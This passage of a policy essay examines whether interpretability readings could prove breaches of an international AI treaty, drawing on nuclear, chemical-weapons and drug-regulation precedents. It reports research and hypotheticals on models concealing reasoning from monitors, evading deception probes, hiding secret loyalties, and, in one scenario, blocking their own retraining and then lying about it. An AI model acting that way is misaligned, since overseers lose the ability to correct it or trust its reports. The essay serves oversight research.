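OpenAI found evidence of the second outcome in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. Its researchers used one model to monitor another's written reasoning during training. The monitored model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often stated its plans in phrases such as "Let's hack". When the researchers penalised these "bad thoughts", the model learned to conceal its intentions and continued to misbehave.

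That experiment concerned written reasoning, but later work has examined internal readings. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from FAR.AI, finds that training a model against a deception detector can lead it either to be honest or to hide its deception, depending on the conditions. A negative result from a detector is therefore weaker evidence of innocence if the model was trained against that detector.

Further training may also reverse concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-service model that had learned to hide product defects. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 55.6 percent of conversations, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught only 39.5 percent of those denials. After more training, the model disclosed defects more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining denials. The researchers could measure this improvement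 because they knew which products were defective, but inspectors would not know what a model was hiding or whether it had stopped.

Developers can spoil this kind of evidence by accident. In about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) to the system that assigned rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two other models.

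In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models were still poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, though it did not know whether this would last. It also restated its commitment not to train directly on that reasoning, but later discovered that it had done so by mistake with several released models.

OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. The evidence ruled out a large and obvious effect, but a model that occasionally mentioned dangerous goals could still have learned to stop mentioning them. The reviewer added that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. A rival government would probably assume this.

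### A duty to look

Supporters of a strict rule can reply that developers should be required to examine their models. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how developers work. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, such as compulsory risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. They also expect companies to take more care if courts and regulators can read the resulting records.

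How well a duty to run the probe works depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose inspectors catch one in ten companies that skip the probe. The fine for skipping it would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the honest company's expected loss of $2 million from running it. If a flag led only to an investigation costing $1 million, the expected loss would be $20,000, and a fine of just over $200,000 would be enough.

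The same duty gives a company much less reason to run the probe if it knows its model has a hidden goal. If a flag alone meant a breach finding, and the probe flagged 94 percent of such models, the company would expect to lose $94 million by running it. The fine for skipping the probe would have to exceed $940 million to make running it the better choice.

Protecting those who report could reduce the fear of a flag. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants suggested *safe harbours*, rules that shield people from liability if they disclose a risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, with conditions that prevent companies from escaping responsibility altogether. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise opposes blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate, and suggests making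 it easier to report anonymously.

However, a safe harbour for companies that report alarming readings conflicts with a rule that lets a reading alone justify a breach finding, because a reported reading would no longer be enough by itself. Only companies that failed to look or hid what they found would still be at risk, and inspectors would prove that failure mainly from records and testimony, as with any other breach by a developer. An agreement could instead protect only the employees who report, but their employer would still have a reason to avoid producing the reading.

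A duty to report also covers only what a developer notices. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases of misbehaviour, and that its monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the training runs behind them. The paper stresses that the company operating a system also controls the records, the labels and the timing of any disclosure.

Whistleblowers can expose a company that hides an alarming reading, but only if they know about it and are safe enough to speak. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblower schemes to help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects, where a state can choose loyal staff, keep evidence from everyone else and threaten people's families. An agreement that relied on such schemes would therefore tend to produce more evidence against open countries than against closed ones,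 even if their models were equally dangerous.

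## Would a reliable reading ever be enough?

Suppose scientists had solved the problems of false alarms and tampering, and every state trusted a machine that could turn a model's weights and activations into an accurate list of its goals and beliefs. Chalmers calls making such lists *thought logging*. For example, a chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement (with 80 percent confidence) that a certain queen move would win, and the goal of making that move.

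The inspectors in the running case use this machine on the flagged model. The log contains a goal of steering government contracts to one company, and a standing intention to lie to any overseer who might remove that goal. Suppose the machine flags every guilty model and one in every million innocent models. If 1 in 100 models is guilty, out of a million models it would flag 10,000 guilty ones and about one innocent one. So any remaining objection to a breach finding must be about something other than accuracy.

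### What a perfect log would leave open

A perfect log could not prove that the model had done anything, so it would not be enough for a conduct line. Even for a property line, inspectors might need facts from outside the model, because what a goal is about can depend on the model's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and seas is not H₂O. When people there say "water," they mean that liquid, even if everything in their heads matches what is in ours. Chalmers thinks that if Putnam is right, the same probably applies to AI systems.

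For example, two identical copies of a model might have the goal of enriching "the company that runs me". If different companies run them, each copy aims to enrich a different one, and the weights do not show which. Chalmers suggests giving the logging system facts about the environment, or letting it use descriptions where those facts are missing. A description such as "the company that runs me" would probably be enough to show a forbidden loyalty, though not to identify the beneficiary.

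### Four possible rules

Negotiators could give internal evidence one of four roles:

- It is never enough alone.
- It is enough in principle, but not with present methods.
- It is enough for a property line if a causal test confirms the mechanism.
- It creates a presumption of breach, which the accused may rebut.

The best argument for never accepting a reading alone is that a reliable one should make other evidence easy to find. If the log shows that the model would sabotage its developer's work after discovering a plan to replace it, inspectors can stage that discovery and watch what the model does. If the model recognises the staging, the log will show this too, and inspectors can try a more convincing version. Requiring a second kind of evidence therefore adds little work when the reading is right, and it protects the accused from a wrong one. The argument is weaker for situations that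 nobody can safely stage, such as a model gaining control of a real power grid.

Behavioural audits already work on models that do not hide what they are. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

Concealment makes the task much harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models rarely admit to. An automated investigator, allowed up to ten guesses per model, succeeded about 37 percent of the time through ordinary conversation and more than 50 percent of the time with its best tools, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internals helped mainly with the easier models. Inspectors who had to find behavioural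 evidence would often fail today, but relying on internal evidence would not solve that problem.

One argument for "not yet" rather than "never" is that an AI system's reasoning may become possible to check in a way that a person's is not. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on American law, points out that nobody can verify whether an official's stated reasons for refusing a disability claim reflect the thinking behind the refusal. The law deals with this by requiring officials to give reasons. The paper argues that overseers could in theory examine an AI system's actual reasoning, though current techniques give only limited insight into large models. If courts rely on outward evidence partly because they cannot read minds, an agreement that says "never" could stay in force after one of the main reasons for it no longer applies.

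But someone would have to decide when the methods had become good enough, and each state would be tempted to choose the date that suited its own developers. The agreement could avoid this by setting a test in advance, such as a maximum rate of false accusations among models that everyone accepts as honest.

The causal-test rule has the most support in recent research. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence of what a model does, of what its behaviour leads to, and of why it behaves that way. They treat claims about a model's intentions as unsupported unless researchers have intervened on the suspected cause and tested other explanations. As good practice, they cite an experiment in which researchers removed a single pattern from several open models. As the researchers had predicted, the models stopped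 refusing harmful requests, and their general abilities barely changed.

Gupta and colleagues write about scientific claims, so applying their view to breach findings extends it. They also accept that weaker evidence can justify monitoring or further investigation. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets a similar condition for treating a machine's statements about itself as evidence. Researchers must identify an internal state independently of the statements it is meant to explain, then alter that state without changing the prompt. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) is more optimistic and predicts that certification bodies will validate claims about models using reproducible causal evidence.

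A causal test can succeed and still be consistent with two explanations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with features related to scheming increased the model's awareness that it was being tested. Steering it with features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, increased that awareness by a similar amount. An accuser who had tried only the scheming features might have taken the result as proof of scheming.

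In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) write, "Validation is not identification." They audited ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that researchers state what kind of intervention they made and list the explanations their evidence does not distinguish between. A red-lines agreement could require the same disclosures and bar a finding of breach as long as the list includes an innocent explanation.

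A failed causal test does not clear the model either. Gupta and colleagues note that the pattern that best predicts a behaviour may not be the one that best controls it.

The case for a rebuttable presumption is that the developer has more of the relevant information. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that when a conversation gives no clue, deciding whether a model's denial is a lie requires careful questioning or knowledge of its training data. The developer has that data, along with earlier versions of the model.

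The developer could also challenge the probe's reliability. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on honest material, such as a model giving wrong answers because a user had asked for them, playing a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive. If the inspectors' probe did the same, there would be little basis left for the presumption against the company in the running case.

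An innocent developer may still have no evidence to rebut the presumption, since no document proves that a model lacks a goal. If a flagged developer has a 32 percent chance of being guilty, as in the earlier calculation, about two thirds of the developers who had to rebut the presumption would be innocent. The presumption is fairest when an innocent developer could realistically produce the missing evidence.

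### When examiners alter the model

If examiners change an internal state and harmful behaviour follows, it is debatable whether the result is still internal-state evidence alone.

One can argue that a reliable reading would not be enough. Chalmers describes an experiment on a program that plays the board game Othello. Researchers used a probe to find the program's internal pattern for a black tile on a certain square, then changed it to the pattern for a white one. The program's moves then better suited a white tile, and this change in behaviour corroborated the probe's reading. Similarly, doctors give some patients a drug that makes the heart work harder, and learn about the heart from how it responds.

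An experiment by OpenAI is a strong reason to take the other view. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give incorrect advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance. The retrained model also gave unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers found a "misaligned persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest in response to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added this pattern to the original model, which had not been trained on the incorrect advice, it also gave misaligned answers.

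If the behaviour of an altered model counted as ordinary behavioural evidence, inspectors could use this method to incriminate a normal model. A model that has learned from novels and history books can represent a villain, and a strong enough alteration may make it act like one.

OpenAI's researchers also subtracted the pattern from the retrained models, which then misbehaved less. This is better evidence that the pattern was causing the misbehaviour, but this test works only if the unaltered model misbehaves, in which case inspectors already have behavioural evidence. If the model has never misbehaved, inspectors can only add something or remove a restraint.

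Removing a restraint is the hardest case to classify. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with the model's awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated more with misuse, though deception and power-seeking changed little. The examiners added no bad motive, so one could compare this to hiding a camera. But the suppressed patterns may also have other effects, such as making the model cautious, in which case the examiners changed its character as well as its view of the situation.

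On balance, behaviour after any of these alterations still counts as internal-state evidence. Inspectors can also look for an ordinary situation that produces the same behaviour in the unaltered model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that this may be practical. In a model built to study awareness of tests, a sentence in the instructions about whether the scenario was an evaluation changed its behaviour more than steering did. If a prompt makes the unaltered model misbehave, that is behavioural evidence, which the internal reading helped inspectors find.

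### Five cases under the four rules

The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same cases. The table shows whether a near-perfect log would be enough to find a breach of a property line.

| What the log shows | Never alone | Enough once methods are good enough | Enough with a causal test | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret loyalty that the developer built in | No. Training records could complete the case. | Yes, unless the line requires proof of design. | Yes, unless the line requires proof of design. | Yes, unless the developer can show another explanation. |
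| A harmful disposition that arose by accident | No. Tests could complete the case. | Yes | Yes | Yes. An innocent origin is no rebuttal. |
| Deception that the model represents but has never acted on | No | Only if the log shows an intention to deceive. | Only if the test separates this model from honest ones. | The clean record may be a rebuttal. |
| A harmful aim that the model sincerely believes is right | No. The model may reveal the aim if asked. | Only if the line forbids the aim itself. | Only if the line forbids the aim itself. | Only if the line forbids the aim itself. |
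| A dangerous capability that nobody has elicited | No. The unaltered model must show it. | Yes, if the ability needs nothing outside the model. | Yes, if the altered model can do the task. | Yes, unless the developer shows that the model cannot do the task. |

### A loyalty that the developer built in

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70 percent of such conversations, and almost never when the views or the politician were different.

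Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew the politician's name. Even with the name, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. When auditors also knew what triggered the loyalty, the trained models showed it in 40 to 50 percent of automated audits. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of them, so behaviour alone would have been poor corroboration here. Training data was much better, because another AI model could pick out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell.

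An internal reading can distinguish loyal models from neutral ones if inspectors have the right model for comparison. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that differed by only about 120 answer tokens (words or parts of words), so that one was loyal to a fictional principal and the other was neutral. A probe separated them perfectly, even on prompts that did not mention the principal. But a real inspector would rarely have a matched neutral model, and the probe for one principal did not work for another. Further analysis suggested that the loyal models had a positive attitude toward the principal but did not treat its interests as a reason to act. A near-perfect log would have to distinguish such an attitude from a motive to act for the principal.

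The definition of secret loyalty matters as much as the log. The Athens participants and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* both require that someone intentionally caused the loyalty, and a log could not show that intention. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* leaves out intention but refers to a model's "outputs or actions", so a model that had never acted on its loyalty might not qualify. A presumption suits this case well because the developer can open its training records.

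### A disposition that arose by accident

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. A log might look much the same if a company had planned the behavior. Under a property line, the log would count equally against the company in both cases, and the company's good faith would matter only in deciding blame.

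Accidental dispositions can also be easy to repair. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to return its misalignment score to zero. That is a reason to order a repair before considering a breach finding, but it doesn't make the original reading less accurate.

A slight harmful tendency may be hard to distinguish from ordinary side effects of training. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and an AI judge rated 5.9 percent of its coherent answers as misaligned. In another test, they scored the same answers in different ways and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. A red line that forbade even slight harmful tendencies might catch many ordinary models.

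### Deception without a single lie

Suppose the log shows that a model represents deception, but the model has committed no deceptive act in ten billion uses. If the log showed only the concept of deception and no intention to deceive, there would be no breach under any of the four rules.

If the log did show an intention to lie, the model's clean record might contradict it. A model that lied in one conversation in a million would have lied about 10,000 times in ten billion conversations. If inspectors could trust that someone would have noticed, the developer would have a strong rebuttal. But the record would mean little if the model intended to lie only when it learned that its overseers planned to retrain it, and it had never learned of such a plan. Inspectors should therefore have to specify when the model would lie before anyone weighs the record.

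A causal test would add little. Examiners could probably make the model lie by strengthening the intention, but they could probably do the same to an honest model, so they would need to compare the two.

### A model that means well

A lie detector will not catch a model that believes what it says. Haralambiev's "Fanatic" model was trained to see its hostility towards people asking about weight loss as protective, and the probes missed it almost entirely.

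It is less clear that sincere belief explains the difference. A probe had missed the Fanatic in every test, but flagged it every time after Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning. Rewording a sincere belief should not make it a lie, so the probe may have been reacting to the wording.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some such models are impossible to detect. The proof assumes that a model's harmful behaviour depends on a *pseudorandom function*, a calculation whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. No practical method could then predict which inputs would trigger the behaviour much better than guessing would. Haralambiev argues that this also applies to probes, because activations are quick to compute from the input. But activations also depend on the weights, which would contain the key, so a probe may have access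 to the key that the proof assumes is secret. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows whether the reasoning of real models becomes this complex.

A near-perfect log would list a model's aim directly, so no one would have to detect a lie. But the aim alone might not establish a breach, because the red line in the running case forbids models that hide a goal and would deceive people to protect it, and a sincere model might do neither. The log also can't show that an aim is wrong. Many people would approve of protecting users from the weight-loss industry and object only to how the Fanatic does it, so states would have to agree in advance on which aims to forbid.

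Inspectors may not need the log, because a model that doesn't treat its aim as wrong will probably reveal it in its answers. The Fanatic was hostile in 94.9 percent of its answers about weight.

### A capability that nobody has seen

Causal tests are much better at proving capabilities than dispositions. Steering can make a harmless model behave maliciously, but it can't easily supply technical knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose the log shows that a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but the model has refused every request for help. If examiners remove the pattern behind its refusals and the altered model writes a recipe that chemists confirm would work, the original model almost certainly had the knowledge.

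A failure would prove less, because altering a model can damage it. OpenAI found that steering a model strongly enough to cause misbehaviour sometimes made its answers incoherent or cut them short.

Whether the unaltered model is "able" to help depends on how the red line is worded and who has the weights. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with the skill can remove the refusals, so the altered model is a fair guide to what the public can obtain. If the weights are secret, ordinary users only have access to a model that refuses, and negotiators might reasonably consider it less dangerous.

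A rule that internal evidence can never prove a breach alone is hardest to defend when the model's weights are public. Under that rule, inspectors could not find a breach until they got the unaltered model to produce the recipe, even though anyone who had downloaded the weights could get the recipe by altering the model as the examiners did.

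## Rules that trigger investigation, testing or a pause

In the running case, the probe's flag raises the probability of a hidden goal to about 32 percent, which is too low to establish a breach but too high to ignore. Nuclear inspectors and drug regulators regularly receive evidence like this, and the law lets them act on it without declaring anyone guilty. Their rules differ most in who can start an investigation and what happens if the accused refuses to cooperate.

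### A tremor in western China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet taken effect, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators planned a network of 321 monitoring stations, some of which record seismic waves or sound while others test the air for radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna processes the measurements. Under the treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023), the centre screens out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts and publishes a figure for how well each event meets its screening criteria. But the member states, not the centre, are responsible for "final judgements" about whether an event was a nuclear test.

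A state that suspects a test can use these measurements, or its own technical information, to request an on-site inspection. The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) sets a strict timetable:

1. The Director-General informs the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which the state must give within 72 hours.
2. The Executive Council votes within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must approve the inspection.
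3. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
4. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval and carry on unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them.
5. They finish within 60 days, unless a majority of the Council allows up to 70 more.

Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods where they can, and they need a separate vote before they may drill. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. After the inspection, the Council considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the right to ask for an inspection.

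No state can use this procedure yet because the treaty still has not taken effect, thirty years after the American president signed it (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

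A current dispute shows why the inspections matter. American officials accuse China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast, which China denies, according to NDTV. In February the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far weaker than an explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the smallest test the network can identify. The organisation's head said it was impossible to assess the cause with confidence "with this data alone". An inspection soon afterwards might have helped to find the cause, but nobody had the power to order one.

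Like these tremors, a probe's flag is a real measurement with several possible causes. An inspecting body could follow the data centre's example and publish the score with its uncertainty, without calling it deception. Negotiators should be more careful about copying the ratification rule, which would let any country with a leading developer prevent inspections everywhere.

### Plutonium samples in North Korea

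In 1992 North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the leftover waste. By July they had found that the two matched neither each other nor North Korea's account of the fuel. The IAEA later wrote that the discrepancies suggested the country had undeclared plutonium, but inspectors could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

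The samples are probably the closest precedent for a flagged reading, because they showed that something was wrong with the official account but not what it was. The Agency spent months looking for an explanation. It took more samples, asked for operating records and sent officials to two sites it suspected were connected with nuclear waste. One had no connection with nuclear work. At the other, the officials saw only the visible part of a building under military control, and the Agency later received information that the building had an underground level.

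On 9 February 1993 the Director General demanded a *special inspection* of the building and one other site. Under the clause quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Agency could make a special inspection if the information from North Korea was "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The Agency had to show only that it could not confirm what North Korea had declared, not that the country was probably building a bomb.

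North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party. The Agency replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what others told it about the sites. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. On 25 February the Agency's Board called for access without delay, and on 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

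On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had not complied with its inspection agreement, because it had denied access. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that all nuclear material had stayed out of weapons, but it did not find that any had gone into them. In May the Security Council voted 13 to none to urge North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to the United Nations.

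The finding was easy to prove because North Korea openly refused access. However, this proof did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The chemical inspection nobody has requested

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a stronger right to inspect one another. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state must let the inspectors in, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

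Stopping a chemical weapons inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member chemical weapons council, while starting a nuclear inspection under the test ban takes 30 votes. If most members abstain, that would therefore block a nuclear inspection but not a chemical one.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. They launched air strikes on Syria instead.

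Several things probably discourage governments from requesting an inspection. The requesting government has to accuse another state openly and may have to reveal intelligence to support the accusation. Inspectors normally have at most 84 hours, so they could miss well-hidden chemicals and leave the accused with a clean report. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Members have quieter options, such as asking another state for an explanation, which it must give within 10 days. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Douma with Syria's consent.

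The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, so it is hard to say whether the right has failed. But the North Korean case suggests one improvement. The IAEA's own staff demanded the special inspection based on their own samples, so no government had to accuse another. Under an AI agreement, the first steps could also begin without an accusation if they started automatically when a score passed the agreed threshold.

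### Signals in American drug law

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people at most, so rare side effects may appear only after it goes on sale. Since 2007, section 505(o)(3) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to order further studies to "assess signals of serious risk". A *signal* is information linking a drug to a serious harm. It may come from doctors' reports or published research, and it does not have to show that the drug caused the harm.

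The FDA can order a study only if it finds that reports of side effects and its own monitoring will not be enough, and a clinical trial only if it finds that a simpler study will not be enough. The company can contest the order through a formal dispute process. It can keep selling the drug during the study, but it breaks the law if it misses the deadlines without good cause, even if the drug proves safe.

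Immediately taking a drug off the market requires much more. Under section 505(e), the health secretary may suspend a drug's approval if it poses "an imminent hazard to the public health". The company gets a fast hearing only after the suspension begins. The secretary must make this decision personally. In 1977, Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of lactic acid.

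A drug study can often explain a safety signal because researchers can compare the number of heart attacks, for example, among people who take the drug and people who do not. Inspectors looking for a hidden goal in an AI model have no such event to count unless the model acts on the goal. Rules for AI can include a power to order tests, like the FDA's, but the results will usually be less conclusive than those of drug studies.

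### A graded rule for AI

These precedents suggest a rule with four steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The time limits here are only illustrations, and they are shorter than the test ban's because developers often replace a model within months.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | The score passes a threshold that the body set in advance. | Technical staff, automatically | 14 days | None, but the developer can submit an explanation. |
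| Mandatory testing | A second team gets the same result, and control questions do not explain it. | Technical staff, unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop them | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | To a technical panel, on scope and secrecy. Testing continues meanwhile. |
| Interim pause | A different kind of test supports the flag, and the possible harm is serious. | A majority of the council, excluding the accuser and the accused | 60 days, with one extension of 60 if there is new evidence | A hearing within 10 days. The pause continues meanwhile. |
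| Breach finding | The reading and independent evidence together make a breach at least 95 percent likely. | An independent tribunal | Before the pause expires | A full appeal. Penalties wait for the result. |

Replication takes few resources, so it does not need a vote. The table's rule for mandatory testing follows the chemical weapons rule, under which an undecided council cannot block an inspection. From the first day, the developer would also have to preserve the weights, training data and records of use.

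In the table, a tribunal decides whether there was a breach, because council members who voted for a pause might want to prove themselves right. Governments may not accept this. Under both the test ban and the IAEA's rules, bodies made up of governments decide whether a state has complied.

The council also needs enough members to hold a vote when the accuser and the accused are both excluded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would limit the computing power developers use for training and would include challenge inspections. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later expand. If one accused the other before any other country joined, excluding both would leave nobody to vote.

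The table places the pause after testing, although the threshold discussed earlier would justify a pause as soon as the probe flags the model. The table's order makes sense if the harm would build up slowly. Suppose, as before, that a mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm a month and a dangerous model would do 50 units, now spread evenly over two years, or about 2.1 units a month. If there is a 32 percent chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm from waiting a month for test results is about 0.67 units (0.32 × 2.1). The expected harm from pausing the model for that month is 0.68 units (0.68 × 1), so the two options are nearly equal.

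If the model might do all the harm at once, for example by copying itself onto other people's computers, the expected harm from waiting a month could be up to 16 (0.32 × 50). The council should therefore have the power to order an early pause in such cases, with the same right to a quick hearing.

### The flagged model under the graded rule

In the running case, a team from a third country first runs the same probe on the same weights and gets the same scores, so the original result was probably not faked. The team also asks control questions about deception whose answers everyone knows. The scores stay low, which suggests that the topic of deception alone did not cause the flags. But rerunning the same probe would repeat many other mistakes, so cautious inspectors leave the probability at 32 percent.

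The inspecting body then orders testing. It already has the weights, so the order covers the training data, earlier versions of the model and the tools that customers use with it. Inspectors give the model a long office task. Partway through, the model finds a plan to retrain it to remove any hidden goals. In several runs, it changes a setting to block the retraining and then tells its overseers that it changed nothing.

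Suppose this result is 20 times as likely from a model with a hidden goal that it would lie to protect as from a model without one. Nobody has measured this likelihood ratio for such a test. The odds after the flag were 47 to 99, so the new odds are

(47 ÷ 99) × 20 = 940 ÷ 99,

which gives a probability of 940 ÷ 1,039, or about 90 percent.

In the earlier example of 10,000 models, the probe flagged 94 that had a hidden goal and 198 that did not. Suppose the new test flags 60 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, which gives the assumed ratio of 20. It would then flag about 56 models with a hidden goal and 6 without one, so about nine in ten of the models it flags would have a hidden goal.

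The calculation assumes that the test and the probe make different mistakes. But a model that responds to every inspection as if it were in a spy story might both set off the probe and commit sabotage in the office task. The second result would then add much less evidence than calculated.

At 90 percent, the council has good grounds for a pause, but the tribunal cannot yet find a breach. To reach 95 percent, it needs further evidence that is slightly more than twice as likely if a breach occurred than if it did not. The training data might supply it, for example, if an expert who has not seen the other results finds a batch of examples that rewarded the model for concealing its preferences.

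The probe's flag would still make a large difference to such a case. Without it, the office task and the training data together would raise the probability from 1 percent to only about 30 percent. A rule like India's, which would exclude the flag itself and admit only what inspectors discovered through it, would therefore prevent a finding. The tribunal could instead count the flag but also require other evidence. That would protect the accused less, and the tribunal would need to know the probe's error rate.

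### When testing finds nothing

The model might also behave perfectly during the office task, even if it has a hidden goal. It may have recognised the test, or the test may not have created the conditions in which it would deceive. Of the 292 flagged models in the example, about 230 would pass, and 38 of those would have a hidden goal. A clean result would therefore roughly halve the probability of a hidden goal, to about 16 percent, which is still far above the original 1 percent.

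A clean result from a less sensitive test would be even weaker evidence of innocence. If the test flagged only 20 percent of guilty models and 1 percent of innocent ones, a positive result would have the same likelihood ratio of 20, but a clean result would reduce the probability of guilt only from 32 to about 28 percent.

Under the losses assumed earlier, the threshold for a pause was about 2 percent, so even 16 percent would justify one. Applying that threshold strictly would keep a model out of use even after it had passed every available test, and many innocent developers would have no way to clear their models.

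A better answer would be to let people keep using the model under conditions. For example, the developer might have to stop it from working unsupervised on its own training or monitoring, and let inspectors check its use for six months. If the conditions cut the possible harm from 50 units to 5, the threshold for a pause would rise to about 17 percent, and the model would fall just below it.

### Refusing access

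If the company or its government refuses to hand over the training data, the inspecting body could treat the refusal as a breach of the duty to cooperate, as in North Korea. The tribunal would have to establish only that the body made a valid request and that the company or the state refused it. It would not need to decide whether the model has a hidden goal, and it should state this in its finding.

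An inspected party can protect secrets without refusing inspection. Both the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention let an inspected state shield information unrelated to the treaty, but a state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. A company might reasonably refuse to send its training data abroad but let inspectors search it at a secure site, and it would be in breach if it refused both.

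If the penalty for refusing inspection were lighter than the penalty for a breach, a guilty developer would refuse. But if a refusal counted as proof of deception, an honest developer with real secrets to protect could be condemned for something it had not done. One solution is to pause the model for as long as the developer refuses, so that a guilty developer cannot profit from the model by keeping inspectors out and an honest one can end this pause by letting them in.

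A government could try to escape by leaving the agreement, as North Korea did. The IAEA answered that its inspection agreement would stay in force for three months after North Korea gave notice. If every extension were used, the first three steps of the graded rule could take 194 days, so an AI agreement would need a notice period of at least seven months. Even then, a pause would be difficult to enforce against a government that had decided to ignore it.

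### Pauses that do not end

Officials may keep extending a pause because they are more likely to be blamed for lifting it if the model later causes harm than for keeping a harmless model out of use. Under the graded rule, a pause expires after 60 days unless the council votes to extend it, citing new evidence. Repeating the original flag would not be enough. The pause could last at most 120 days, except in cases of refusal.

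Even a shorter pause can have permanent effects, because customers may have moved to a competitor by the time the company is allowed to sell its model again. Partly compensating developers that the tribunal clears would make the rule fairer and give the inspecting body a reason not to order pauses lightly. The test ban has a more limited version of this, under which the inspected state would be reimbursed for the cost of hosting the inspectors but not for lost business.

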